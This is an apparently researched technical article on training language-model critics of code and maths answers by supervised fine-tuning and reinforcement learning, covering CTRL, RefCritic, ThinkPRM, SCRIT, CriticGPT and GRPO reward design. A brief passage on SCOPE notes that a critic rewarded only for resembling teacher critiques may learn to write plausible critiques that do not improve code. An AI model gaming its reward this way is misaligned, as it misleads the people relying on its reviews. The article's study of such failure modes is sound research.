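# Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for training open critic models

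## What is a critic model, and what are the two ways to train one?

A critic model is a language model that reads a problem and another model's answer to it, then writes a critique, which is an assessment of that answer in words. The model that wrote the answer is the generator (many papers call it the actor or the policy model). Most critiques end in a verdict that judges the answer correct or incorrect or, for a solution in numbered steps, identifies the first wrong step. If the generator reads the critique and answers again, its second answer is a refinement. Most open work on training critics deals with code and mathematics, because a program can check the answers.

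The word "critic" has an older meaning in reinforcement learning, where it refers to a value network that predicts how much reward a model can expect. A value network outputs only a number, while a critic model writes text.

In scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work is hard to check, a critic points out problems to a human judge. The open critics of 2025 mostly write critiques for the generator instead.

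Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, give a short example from CTRL, their critic model for code. The task is to write a Python function that checks whether every odd position in a list holds an odd number. The generator, Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder, wrote a function that checks whether each number has the same parity as its position, so it also requires even numbers at even positions. The function should accept the list [1, 3], because Python counts from zero and the only odd position, position 1, holds a 3. It rejects the list because position 0 holds a 1.

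CTRL's critique starts with an analysis that identifies this mistake. It then suggests testing directly whether the number at each odd position is odd, and ends with the verdict "Incorrect". The generator receives the problem, its own first attempt and the critique. A refinement that follows the advice checks only positions 1, 3, 5 and so on. The critic is told not to write out the solution, because the generator could then copy the answer without using the criticism. Researchers call that failure answer leakage.

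### Judging and helping

Giving a verdict and giving advice take different skills. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) calls the first discriminability, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and the second helpfulness, the ability to give feedback that leads to a better answer. A critic could correctly reject the function above but offer only vague advice such as "check your logic". It could also give sensible-sounding advice about a function that needed no change.

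Two OpenAI studies suggest that detecting a flaw and describing it are skills that don't simply follow from each other. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) compared how well models could tell that an answer had a flaw with how well they could state the flaw. They found no clear trend of the second ability catching up with the first as models grew, and concluded that even large models may have relevant knowledge that they don't express in their critiques. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found a gap in the other direction when they compared critics with classifiers trained only to estimate whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the tenth of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, the critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. This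 second comparison is loose, because the classifiers and critics were separate models with different training data.

### How researchers measure a critic

The most common measure of helpfulness is Pass@1, the share of problems that the generator solves in a single attempt. Researchers measure it before and after refinement. The difference is the share of answers that went from wrong to right minus the share that went from right to wrong. The latter share is called the regression rate.

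Xie and colleagues tested an untrained critic on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. Qwen2.5-Coder solved 7.88% of the problems at first. When given its own critiques, it corrected wrong answers to 2.30% of the problems and spoiled right answers to 1.82%, which left it at 8.36%. The paper describes the 2.30% and 1.82% as fractions of the initially wrong and initially right answers, but the figures add up only as shares of all problems. The 1.82% regression rate therefore means that nearly a quarter of the initially right answers became wrong.

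The same critic can help one generator and harm another. To show why critiquing ability matters, Xie and colleagues simulate a weak critic under which a right answer stays right with probability 0.7 and a wrong answer becomes right with probability 0.15. Suppose that the generator starts with 10% of its answers right. One round of refinement brings it to

$$0.10 \times 0.7 + 0.90 \times 0.15 = 0.205,$$

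about twice as good as before. A generator that starts at 80% would fall to 59% under the same probabilities. The break-even point is one third: above that, this critic does more harm than good unless its verdicts keep the generator from touching right answers.

Verdict accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the truth, measures judgment directly, but it can be misleading when most answers are right or most are wrong. On those CodeContests answers, a critic that called every answer incorrect would score 92%.

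Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, deal with this by scoring wrong and right solutions separately. Their benchmark holds 3,400 step-by-step solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to Olympiad questions. For each one the critic must name the earliest wrong step or conclude that there is none. Later steps do not count, because a valid deduction from a false premise is hard to call right or wrong. Annotators with doctoral-level mathematics supplied the labels, and the team threw out about 30% of the solutions because too few annotators agreed. If $a_w$ is the critic's accuracy on wrong solutions and $a_c$ its accuracy on correct ones, its score is their harmonic mean:

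$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_w\,a_c}{a_w + a_c}$$

The F1 here is the harmonic mean of a critic's accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on wrong ones, whereas the usual F1 combines precision and recall. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A critic that scores 90% on correct solutions and 30% on wrong ones gets an F1 of 45%, where the ordinary average would be 60%, and a critic that approves everything gets zero.

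### Training by imitation and training by reward

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example texts. For a critic, each example consists of a problem $x$, an answer $y$ and a written critique $c$. The critique may come from a person, from a stronger model, or from a model that has seen extra information such as test results. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepCritic*, a system for criticising mathematics, use the standard loss:

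$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y,c)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[-\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x, y)\right]$$

Here $\pi_\theta(c \mid x,y)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the example critique, and $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of examples. The logarithm splits into a sum over tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model generates. Training lowers the total loss. A token adds almost nothing to the loss if the model assigns it a probability near 1 as the next token, and adds 4.6 if that probability is 0.01.

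This formula doesn't measure whether the critique is true or useful. The verdict is only a word or two among several hundred, and a wrong verdict counts no more than any other unlikely word. The model also trains only on text that someone else wrote, but in use it has to continue its own. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of both methods, that small departures from the examples can compound as a result.

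Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model write its own critiques, scores each with a reward $r$, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x,y)}\left[r(x,y,c)\right].$$

In reinforcement learning, the reward might be 1 if the critic's verdict matches the known correct one, or 1 if the answer revised using its critique passes its tests. This method requires a way to score the critic's output, but no example critiques written in advance.

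Most open critics use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). For one problem and answer, the model writes a group of $G$ critiques, which receive rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$. Each critique then gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

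If two of eight critiques earn a reward of 1 and the other six earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two successful critiques get an advantage of about +1.73 and become more likely, and the other six get about −0.58 and become less likely. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero, so the rewards from that group don't contribute to the update. GRPO also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalises drift from a fixed reference model. Because GRPO compares critiques within a group, it doesn't need the value network that the older algorithm Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains alongside the model.

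### CriticGPT and its open substitutes

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models to imitate critiques that people had written, mostly of text summaries, and released the training data. In June 2024, OpenAI announced CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model for criticising code, which it had trained on human preferences instead.

McAleese and colleagues had contractors insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and describe each bug as if they had caught it in a code review. The contractors also tested each bug on an existing critic, which was supposed to miss it in at least one of three attempts. The contractor who inserted the bug then ranked its description together with several critiques written by models. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used PPO to train the critic to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. The inserted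 bug gave raters something definite to look for. Critics trained without the tampered code were much worse, and the researchers suspect this was because raters agreed less.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons on errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, although the people writing the human critiques had spent a median of about fifty minutes on each. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reprints an example in which ChatGPT's code was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". The code checked only that the path began with those characters, so it would also have accepted a folder named "/safedir-old". CriticGPT caught this error, but its full critique also overstated several lesser points. In general, it invented bugs more often than human reviewers did. It was less useful on hard competition problems, where contractors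 who had to pick the working program out of two did not do significantly better with a critique.

Outside groups could not build on any of this directly. OpenAI kept the dataset, because it came from the training data of the production ChatGPT, and neither the paper nor the announcement came with model weights. Collecting the rankings had taken several months of contractors' work. What open groups had in its place were facts that a computer could look up or test:

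- Programming problems come with test suites. Xie and colleagues trained CTRL on 18,820 such problems and ran every refinement against the tests.
- Many mathematics problems have known final answers. Tang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *RefCritic*, filtered about 120,000 of them from a public collection.
- PRM800K, a public dataset from OpenAI, has human labels for single steps of mathematical solutions. Yang and colleagues used these to check which step a critic names as the first wrong one.

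These sources are easy to collect and hard to dispute, but none of them grades the text of the critique. A failed test shows that the code is wrong, but not whether the bug the critic described exists. Final answers can even mislead, because a solution can contain a wrong step and still reach the correct answer. Among solutions with a correct final answer, Zheng and colleagues found a wrong step in 3.5% of those to grade-school problems and 51.8% of those to problems from Omni-MATH, an Olympiad-level set. A critic that spots such a step and correctly calls the solution incorrect would lose reward.

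### Why most RL critics begin with SFT

A group with a reward could in principle train a critic by RL alone, without first fine-tuning it on written critiques. CriticGPT's published training steps don't include this fine-tuning. CTRL, DeepCritic, RefCritic and Critique-RL all start with it, though they describe the result as RL.

One reason to fine-tune before RL is that a program has to find the verdict in a critique to score the critique, and an untrained model often ignores the required format. Tang and colleagues had a stronger model write critiques, then discarded those that reached a wrong verdict, broke the instructions or risked revealing the solution. They fine-tuned on the roughly 10,000 remaining critiques, then began RL.

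The other reason is that RL can only reinforce critiques that the model already writes now and then, and Xie and colleagues point out that few possible critiques lead to a successful revision. If no critique in a group succeeds, GRPO has no basis for favouring one over another. SFT makes it more likely that at least one succeeds. A finding in *DeepSeekMath* is consistent with this, though it concerns solving problems, not criticising solutions. After RL, the model's most frequent answer over many attempts was right more often, but the chance that at least one attempt was right did not improve. RL seemed to make the model more likely to give correct answers that it could already produce.

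The first stage does not need a stronger teacher. Xi and colleagues took their examples from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model as small as the critic they were training, and kept the critiques that led to correct refinements. Selecting examples by their results makes the imitation stage somewhat like reinforcement learning.

The experiments therefore compare a critic after SFT with the same critic after SFT and then RL, and rarely compare SFT alone with RL alone. The second critic has had more training and usually more data. Yang and colleagues, for instance, used about 4,500 written critiques for SFT and up to 40,700 labelled solutions for RL. Some of the improvement that appears to come from RL may come from the extra examples.

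## What does a critic learn by imitating written critiques, and when is that enough?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) clearly improves critics' verdicts, but its effect on their advice is less clear. When Tang and colleagues fine-tuned two critics for RefCritic, the verdicts became more accurate, but the generator gained very little from reading the critiques. Other groups have had good results with SFT alone, mostly for critics that rank or correct answers themselves, so no separate generator has to follow their advice.

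### The SFT recipe

Most groups follow the same four steps. They collect answers to problems with known solutions, have a model critique each answer, discard the critiques that fail certain checks (rejection sampling), and fine-tune the critic on the rest.

The training answers have to include both right and wrong ones, since a critic that saw only wrong answers could learn to reject everything. Two experiments suggest using more wrong answers than right ones. In *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a critic called SCRIT scored 41.0 at finding errors when three quarters of its training answers were wrong, and 38.1 when one quarter were. In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) trained models to criticise their own answers and got the best results with two critiques of wrong answers for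 every critique of a right one. Both effects are small, and Wang and colleagues measured how well the models solved problems afterwards, not how well they criticised.

The basic check compares the critique's verdict with whether the answer is actually correct. A critique can pass by luck: if the writer guesses whether each answer is right, half of its critiques pass, and the critic then learns from reasoning that had nothing to do with the verdict. Checking every step is stricter. On a wrong solution with eight steps, a writer that can tell only that something is wrong has about a one-in-eight chance of guessing the first wrong step.

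In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained one critic on 65,000 critiques whose judgments matched human labels at every step, and another on 128,000 critiques that only had to be right about the final answer. When they used each critic to guide a search for solutions to mathematics problems, the one trained on the smaller, more strictly checked set did clearly better.

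Research groups disagree about whether a critique may contain the answer. RefCritic forbids this to prevent answer leakage. SCRIT requires each critique to end with a corrected solution, because the critic itself makes the repair. A rise in accuracy after a SCRIT critique therefore shows that the critic can fix the answer, but it doesn't show that another model could have fixed it by following the criticism.

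### Who writes the critiques?

The simplest source of written critiques is a stronger model. RefCritic, for example, trained its 14-billion-parameter critics on critiques from a 32-billion-parameter model. Imitation limits the critic to problems the stronger model can detect, so this approach cannot improve the strongest model available.

A model can also write better critiques if it sees information that the critic will not have later. Xie and colleagues did this for code by showing the model test results. Tang, Li and colleagues did it for mathematics in SCRIT. Without help, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct often approved wrong solutions step by step, which they call rubber-stamping. They therefore showed it a correct solution to the same problem and had it describe the main ideas of that solution before criticising the wrong one. The model then checked its own corrected solution without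 the reference, and they kept the critique only if the model found no error. They also left the reference out of the training input, so the critic had to learn to find the error without it.

About half of 665,000 problem-solution pairs yielded a critique that passed the filter, and balancing right and wrong solutions left 170,000 examples. The pass rate fell from 92% on grade-school problems to 27% on Olympiad problems, so the filter removed most of the hard cases, where a critic would be most useful.

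Tang, Li and colleagues compared this method with two others on the same problems, measuring how often the critic's correction reached the right answer. The untrained model's corrections did so 53.0% of the time.

| How the model got its training critiques | Correct after the critic's correction |
|---|---|
| No training | 53.0% |
| It criticised solutions without help | 55.1% |
| It inserted a bug in a correct solution, then criticised that | 49.0% |
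| It first studied a correct solution | 58.3% |

Training the critic on bugs inserted by a model made it worse than no training. These bugs were simple and repetitive, such as basic arithmetic errors and mixed-up variables. CriticGPT also learned from inserted bugs, but people wrote them.

Two later studies examine how much the hidden information matters. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained agents, which are models that complete a task through a series of actions, such as looking up a booking and then changing it. Google's Gemma 4 31B reviewed each action of a weaker agent. For every wrong action, Gemma wrote a critique and a corrected action, and the agent then learned to reproduce both. Gemma could see the correct actions and the grading criteria, and had a detailed prompt describing the kinds of mistakes to look for.

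The researchers removed each kind of help in turn and trained three agents on the resulting critiques. Removing the hidden information lowered the agents' success rate on airline and retail tasks by an average of 7.5 percentage points, and replacing the detailed prompt with a minimal one lowered it by about 2.7. The smallest agent's success rate fell the most in both cases, while the agent based on NVIDIA's Nemotron did no worse with the minimal prompt. These agents never write critiques when they are used, so the experiment tests how useful the critiques are for training agents, not how good a critic becomes.

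Seeing the correct answer can also mislead the model that writes the training critiques. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a 32-billion-parameter model verify each mathematical solution 16 times without seeing the answer. They kept one verification that matched the majority vote on every step, and trained a 14-billion-parameter critic on the results. When the critic wrote out its reasons, it reached an F1 of 65.7 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a critic can find the first wrong step. A critic trained on verifications by a model that had seen the correct final answer reached 63.2. Rahman and colleagues explain that seeing the answer made the verifier focus on the outcome, so it approved flawed steps in solutions that ended correctly and rejected sound steps in solutions that did not.

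Verification with the known answer still beat a single verification without it, which gave 59.8. The choice therefore depends partly on compute, since voting over sixteen attempts helps more than knowing the answer. Voting also worked without a stronger teacher. Critics that output only a label for each step reached 65.1 with a verifier no larger than the critic, compared with 67.5 with the larger verifier.

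These results are probably consistent because the hidden information differed. Zeng and colleagues' reviewer saw which actions were correct, which is relevant to every step, while a final answer only shows how the solution should end. SCRIT's writer sometimes made a similar mistake even with a full reference solution, approving every intermediate step and then rejecting the last one because the numbers differed. The self-check is meant to remove such critiques, and without it SCRIT's error-finding score fell from 40.2 to 37.2.

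Training a model on its own critiques can help even without hidden information, provided the critiques are filtered. Wang and colleagues had reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, criticise their own solutions, and kept only the critiques that ended correctly. Their main test critic was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its much larger model R1. They also trained a copy on critiques written by R1. Each critic then read and corrected another model's answers to the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American competition for strong secondary-school students. Before training on critiques, the critic fixed one wrong answer and made two right ones wrong. After training on its own critiques, it fixed four and made one wrong. The copy trained on R1's critiques did better by only two problems, fixing six and making one wrong.

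### RefCritic's test of SFT alone

Before turning to reinforcement learning, Tang and colleagues tested whether SFT was enough. They used two 14-billion-parameter generators, the chat model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the reasoning model R1-Qwen-14B, which DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They fine-tuned each generator on the roughly 10,000 filtered critiques, written by a larger relative of R1-Qwen-14B, and tested the resulting critic on that generator's answers to AIME 2025. The generator revised an answer only if the critic rejected it.

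| Generator and critic | Verdict accuracy | Pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, no critic | – | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, untrained critic | 51.8% | 14.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, critic after SFT | 80.6% | 15.0% |
| R1-Qwen-14B, no critic | – | 49.2% |
| R1-Qwen-14B, untrained critic | 71.5% | 52.1% |
| R1-Qwen-14B, critic after SFT | 78.9% | 51.4% |

SFT raised the Qwen critic's verdict accuracy by almost 29 points, but it raised the generator's Pass@1 after refinement by only half a point. The researchers concluded that SFT teaches critics to judge answers but not to write feedback that helps the generator improve them.

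An accuracy of 80.6% may be lower than a critic would get by always answering "incorrect". The generator got only 14.4% of its answers right, so if the test answers reflect that rate, such a critic would score 85.6%. The paper also doesn't report accuracy separately for right and wrong answers. A critic that recognised about 81% of both kinds would score 80.6%, but so would one that rejected 90% of wrong answers and approved only 25% of right ones. Some of the improvement may therefore come from answering "incorrect" more often.

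Indiscriminate rejection can't be the whole explanation, however. The researchers also used the critic to filter 64 answers to each problem, discarding those it rejected and choosing the most common answer among the rest. On AIME 2024, this raised the Qwen generator's accuracy from 16.6% to 23.9%, which indiscriminate rejection could not have done. On AIME 2025, the same filtering raised accuracy only from 23.3% to 23.4%.

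The reasoning model's answers test judgment better, because about half of them were right and a critic that always answered "incorrect" would score only about 51%. The verdicts were already good before training and improved by 7 points. In the table above, the trained critic helped slightly less than the untrained one, but the paper's main results on the same exam reverse the order, with 50.0% for the untrained critic and 51.3% for the trained one. It is safer to conclude that SFT made little difference to how much the critic helped than that it did harm.

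Tang and colleagues read the critiques and found that many reached the right verdict through shallow or faulty reasoning. Many also located an error without explaining how to fix it, and the advice was often vague or just restated the problem. They don't say how many critiques had each fault.

### Why the advice stayed weak

One explanation is that the loss gives the words that explain a mistake no more weight than the verdict. If 20 of a critique's 500 tokens explain the mistake, they contribute only 4% of the terms in the loss. A critic can therefore learn to imitate its teacher's style long before it learns to find the same mistakes.

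The critiques also came from a larger model, and a smaller model may copy the form of a check that it cannot carry out. Zeng and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained three small agents to shop in a simulated online store by imitating the actions of a stronger agent, which succeeded on 53% of tasks. The small agents' success rates fell from between 24% and 43% to between 15% and 19%. They kept searching for products until they ran out of turns, because they had learned how the stronger agent searched but not when it stopped. Training the same three agents on critiques of their own mistakes, together with corrected actions, raised their success rates to between 59% and 65%. Imitating a stronger model can still work, as it did with R1's critiques in Wang and colleagues' test.

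RefCritic trained its Qwen critic on only the teacher's final feedback, with the long reasoning removed. The resulting critiques averaged fewer than 500 tokens, which the paper cites as a sign of shallow analysis. Some of that shallowness must come from the examples, since the critic never saw the reasoning behind them. The other critic learned from the full reasoning and wrote about 3,000 tokens per critique, but its advice also helped little.

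Finally, the process never measured whether the advice worked, so a vague critique with the right verdict counted as a good example. This seems the most likely cause, because the generator had room to improve. It reached 21.2% on the same exam with a critic that had also been trained with reinforcement learning (RL). But checking whether advice works doesn't strictly require RL. Xi and colleagues selected their training critiques by whether the refinement came out right. RefCritic did not try this in its SFT experiment, so its result is evidence against SFT on critiques chosen for their verdicts, but leaves open how far SFT could get with critiques that led to correct refinements.

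### ThinkPRM: strong verdicts from 1,000 critiques

The best-known success of SFT alone is ThinkPRM, a critic that Khalifa and colleagues trained. It is a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution so that a program can choose the best of several solutions or abandon a bad one early. Most of these models are classifiers that output only numbers, but ThinkPRM writes out its reasoning about each step and labels the step correct or incorrect.

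Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview wrote the critiques of solutions from PRM800K. Khalifa and colleagues kept 1,000 that followed the format, agreed with the human label on every step, and stayed within 4,096 tokens. These critiques used about 8,000 step labels, roughly 1% of the 712,000 they used to train a classifier for comparison. Fine-tuning the 14-billion-parameter critic took an hour and a half on a single GPU.

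The table shows the F1 of four models on Olympiad problems from ProcessBench, before and after this training. The score here appears to depend only on whether the critic correctly accepts or rejects the whole solution, which is easier than identifying the first wrong step. An output counts as unusable if, for example, it keeps repeating itself or never gives a verdict.

| Base model | F1 before | F1 after | Unusable outputs before | Unusable outputs after |
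|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 76.3 | 51.4% | 1.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 73.4 | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 87.3 | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 73.1 | 7.9% | 15.1% |

Much of this improvement seems to come from teaching the models to do the assigned task. Random answers would score 39.1, so the smallest model probably scored 5.0 more because it failed to answer properly than because it couldn't judge solutions. Before training, the models sometimes tried to solve the problem themselves instead of checking the solution, or kept writing until they reached the length limit.

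A better prompt can produce part of the improvement that fine-tuning does. When Khalifa and colleagues asked the untrained QwQ model to look for the first wrong step before giving its verdict, its F1 rose from 50.6 to 65.4, about two thirds of the gain from fine-tuning. For R1-Qwen-14B, the better prompt accounted for about a third of the gain.

ThinkPRM also did well at choosing among solutions. When the 14-billion-parameter version picked the answers, accuracy was 8% higher than with the classifier on graduate-level physics questions and 4.5% higher on programming problems, though ThinkPRM had trained only on mathematics. The physics set has only 86 questions, so the 8% difference is about seven questions.

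Tang and colleagues later tested ThinkPRM against their own critic and got a much less favourable result. On ProcessBench's usual task, finding the first wrong step, the 14-billion-parameter ThinkPRM scored 63.3, while R1-Qwen-14B, the model it was fine-tuned from, scored 68.8. The test may have put ThinkPRM at a disadvantage, because a separate model had to infer from each critique which step ThinkPRM had rejected. But if the result holds, fine-tuning made the critic better at judging whole solutions and slightly worse at locating the error.

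### Critics that correct the answer themselves

SCRIT's results are more modest, but they cover correction as well as the verdict. The critic corrected 39.7% of deliberately wrong solutions before training and 50.0% after. On an even mix of right and wrong solutions, accuracy after correction rose from 57.7% to 62.1%. The gain was smallest on the model's own solutions, from 61.7% to 62.9%, which is the setting where a model would use critiques to improve itself.

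Tang, Li and colleagues also changed the scoring of ProcessBench after noticing that a critic can pick out the faulty step without correctly identifying the error in it. In one problem about counting handshakes, the critic correctly rejected the second step, but its correction gave 22 handshakes instead of 12. Their version also requires the critic's correction to reach the right answer, but allows the step it picks to be off by one. SCRIT raised the average score on this test and a similar one from 37.8 to 45.0, compared with 58.9 for OpenAI's o1-mini.

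The gains in these experiments may partly reflect better problem-solving. In Wang and colleagues' AIME test, a 7-billion-parameter critic trained on its own critiques raised another model's accuracy from 23.3% to 33.3%. Yet even before that training, the critic solved 55.6% of the same problems when it worked alone, so using its own answers would have given higher accuracy than having it critique the other model's.

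### When SFT is enough

The evidence for SFT is strongest when the critic only has to judge or rank answers. ThinkPRM needed few labels for this, and ScalePRM needed no human labels or known answers. Both still had to select critiques carefully, and both did so with filters applied to individual steps.

The base model must also be able to do the checking that the examples demonstrate. A 1.5-billion-parameter ThinkPRM scored an F1 of 76 at accepting or rejecting whole solutions. A SCRIT critic of the same size scored 12.5 when it had to locate an error and correct it, compared with 45.1 for the 72-billion-parameter version. The comparison between ThinkPRM and SCRIT is rough because they had different base models and training data. However, Wang and colleagues also found that their smallest models gained little.

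The training critiques should suit how the model reasons. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a public set of short critiques, its accuracy on AIME 2024 problems fell from 55.6% to 44.8%. Fine-tuning it on its own long critiques instead raised accuracy to 60.2%.

If a separate generator has to repair the answer, a critique needs more than a correct verdict to be a good training example. Developers also have to test what the generator does with the critique, either when choosing examples for SFT or through a reward in RL. Even then, SFT can be a useful first stage. Zeng and colleagues ran the same RL on an agent from three starting points: the untrained model, a version trained on a stronger agent's actions, and a version trained on critiques of its own mistakes. The critique-trained agent finished about 5 points ahead of both others on new tasks,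 and it matched the best result from the untrained starting point after 60 of the 300 training steps.

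## What can a critic be rewarded for?

No program can read a critique and grade its advice, so reinforcement learning (RL) has to score something related that a program can check. Researchers have scored the critic's verdict, the generator's second answer, and specific errors the critique names. When no program can check the result, another language model scores it.

In the formulas below, $x$ is the problem, $y$ the generator's first answer, $c$ the critique and $y'$ the refinement. $R(y)$ is 1 if an answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. $v(c)$ is 1 if the critique's verdict is "correct" and 0 if it is "incorrect".

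### Rewarding the verdict

A verdict reward is 1 when the critic's verdict matches the truth:

$$r_{\text{verdict}} = \mathbb{1}\left[v(c) = R(y)\right]$$

RefCritic and Critique-RL both use this formula. *SWE-Critix* (2026), which trains critics to judge whether a coding agent's work passes its tests, uses +1 for a match and −1 otherwise. The two versions are equivalent under GRPO, because adding a constant to every reward in a group, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged.

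The verdict reward is easy to use because it needs no example critiques or refinements. In *SWE-Critix*, 91.3% of the training data had test results but no written reasoning to imitate, and all of it could still be used for RL.

Some answers are only partly right, so a critic can be rewarded for how close its grade is to an expert's. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts grade mathematical proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1. If the experts' grade is $s$ and the critic's grade is $s'$, the reward is $1 - |s' - s|$. A critic that gives 0.5 to a proof that deserves 0 earns half the maximum reward.

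The verdict reward depends only on whether the verdict is right. If all eight critiques of an answer reach the right verdict, each has an advantage of zero, even if one pinpoints the bug and the other seven are vague.

### Rewarding a successful fix

A fix reward depends on the refinement:

$$r_{\text{fix}} = R(y')$$

The idea of rewarding a critic for improving another model's revised answers goes back to Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2023), in *RL4F*. They could use GPT-3 but not retrain it, so they trained a much smaller critic, with 770 million parameters, to help it improve its answers. They first fine-tuned the critic on written critiques and then used PPO to raise the quality of GPT-3's revisions.

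Their rewards were not yet a simple 1 or 0. For summaries and plans, the reward was the word overlap between the revised answer and a reference text. For sorting a list of words alphabetically, it depended on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions would turn the revised list $y'$ into the correct list $y^*$:

$$r = 1 - \frac{\text{edits}(y', y^*)}{\max(|y'|, |y^*|)}$$

A revised list of three words that should have had a fourth needs one edit, so it earns 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

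The sorting task shows why the researchers wanted a reward based on results. GPT-3 sorted 63.7% of the lists correctly by itself. With critiques from the fine-tuned critic, its accuracy fell to 38.9%, because the critic had learned from artificial mistakes that GPT-3 didn't necessarily make. After RL, accuracy rose to 66.1%, but GPT-3 reached 65.9% without any critic when the prompt told it to improve its answer. On this task, RL mostly recovered the accuracy lost through supervised fine-tuning. RL worked better on plans and summaries, where the critic beat the simple prompt on almost every measure of similarity to the reference.

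*Retroformer* (Yao, Heinecke and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to agents that try a task several times. After each attempt, a small model writes a reflection on what went wrong, and the agent reads it before trying again. In one example, an untrained model's reflection rephrased the failed steps as a new plan, so the agent repeated its mistake. Yao and colleagues scored each reflection by the change in the agent's result, $G_{i+1} - G_i$, where $G_i$ is the score of attempt $i$. They reported that success rates improved by 18% on questions that require searching, 36% on simulated household tasks and 4% on online shopping. The reflection model was given the score of the previous attempt, so unlike most critics it didn't have to work out whether the attempt had failed.

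CTRL uses the strict version for code, where $R(y')$ is 1 if the refinement passes every test and 0 otherwise. On hard problems, every critique in a group can therefore get zero reward. *SCOPE* (2026), another code critic, adds a second reward for similarity to critiques written by a teacher model. This reward can still rank critiques when no refinement succeeds, and it brings some imitation back into RL. *SCOPE* warns that without the test-based reward, the critic may learn to write plausible critiques that don't improve the code.

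### Taking the first answer into account

The fix reward gives the same credit for repairing a wrong answer as for leaving a right one alone. Two variants try to separate these cases. The first, which Xi and colleagues tested for Critique-RL, is the change in correctness:

$$r_{\Delta} = R(y') - R(y)$$

It gives +1 for a repair, 0 for no change and −1 when a right answer becomes wrong. This looks like a useful penalty for spoiling right answers, but under GRPO it has no effect. All critiques in a group discuss the same first answer, so $R(y)$ is the same number for each of them. Subtracting it lowers every reward and the mean by the same amount and leaves the standard deviation alone:

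$$A_i = \frac{\left(R(y'_i) - R(y)\right) - \left(\text{mean}\,R(y') - R(y)\right)}{\text{std}\left(R(y') - R(y)\right)} = \frac{R(y'_i) - \text{mean}\,R(y')}{\text{std}\,R(y')}$$

Suppose the first answer was right and two of eight critiques led the generator to replace it with a wrong one. The fix rewards are six ones and two zeros, and the change rewards are six zeros and two minus ones. In both cases, the harmless critiques get an advantage of about +0.58 and the harmful ones about −1.73.

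The result is almost as general for other policy-gradient methods, a family that includes PPO and GRPO. Subtracting a number that doesn't depend on the critique leaves the average update unchanged, though it can make the updates less noisy. The subtraction is useful in Retroformer, which doesn't compare several reflections on the same attempt. Without it, a poor reflection on an easy task could score higher than an excellent one on a hard task.

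The second variant, which Xi and colleagues call the correction reward, favours repairs:

$$r_{\text{correction}} = \begin{cases} 1.0 & \text{if } R(y)=0 \text{ and } R(y')=1 \\ 0.2 & \text{if } R(y)=1 \text{ and } R(y')=1 \\ 0 & \text{if } R(y')=0 \end{cases}$$

Standard GRPO cancels this change too. When the first answer is wrong, the possible rewards are still 1 and 0. When it is right, they are 0.2 and 0, but dividing by the standard deviation removes the factor of 0.2. In the example of eight critiques, the mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is about 0.087, so the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73.

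The 0.2 does matter if the algorithm skips the division. In that case, a critique that spoils a right answer loses only a fifth as much reward as one that fails to repair a wrong answer, so training focuses on repairs. Xi and colleagues describe their method only as policy gradient, but it apparently preserved this difference in reward, since the correction reward made their critics more aggressive than the other two rewards did.

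*ReCrit* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses similar weights, but it trains a model to answer scientific questions and then respond to criticism, rather than training a critic. The criticism comes from fixed templates that challenge the answer, ask for a check or express agreement, without adding any scientific knowledge. The reward is +1 for correcting a wrong answer, +0.6 for keeping a right one, −1 for abandoning a right one and −0.1 for staying wrong.

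Here the weights have an effect under GRPO because each group contains several first answers to the same question, some right and some wrong. If the critic were trained on one answer at a time, these four weights would give it the same advantages as the plain fix reward.

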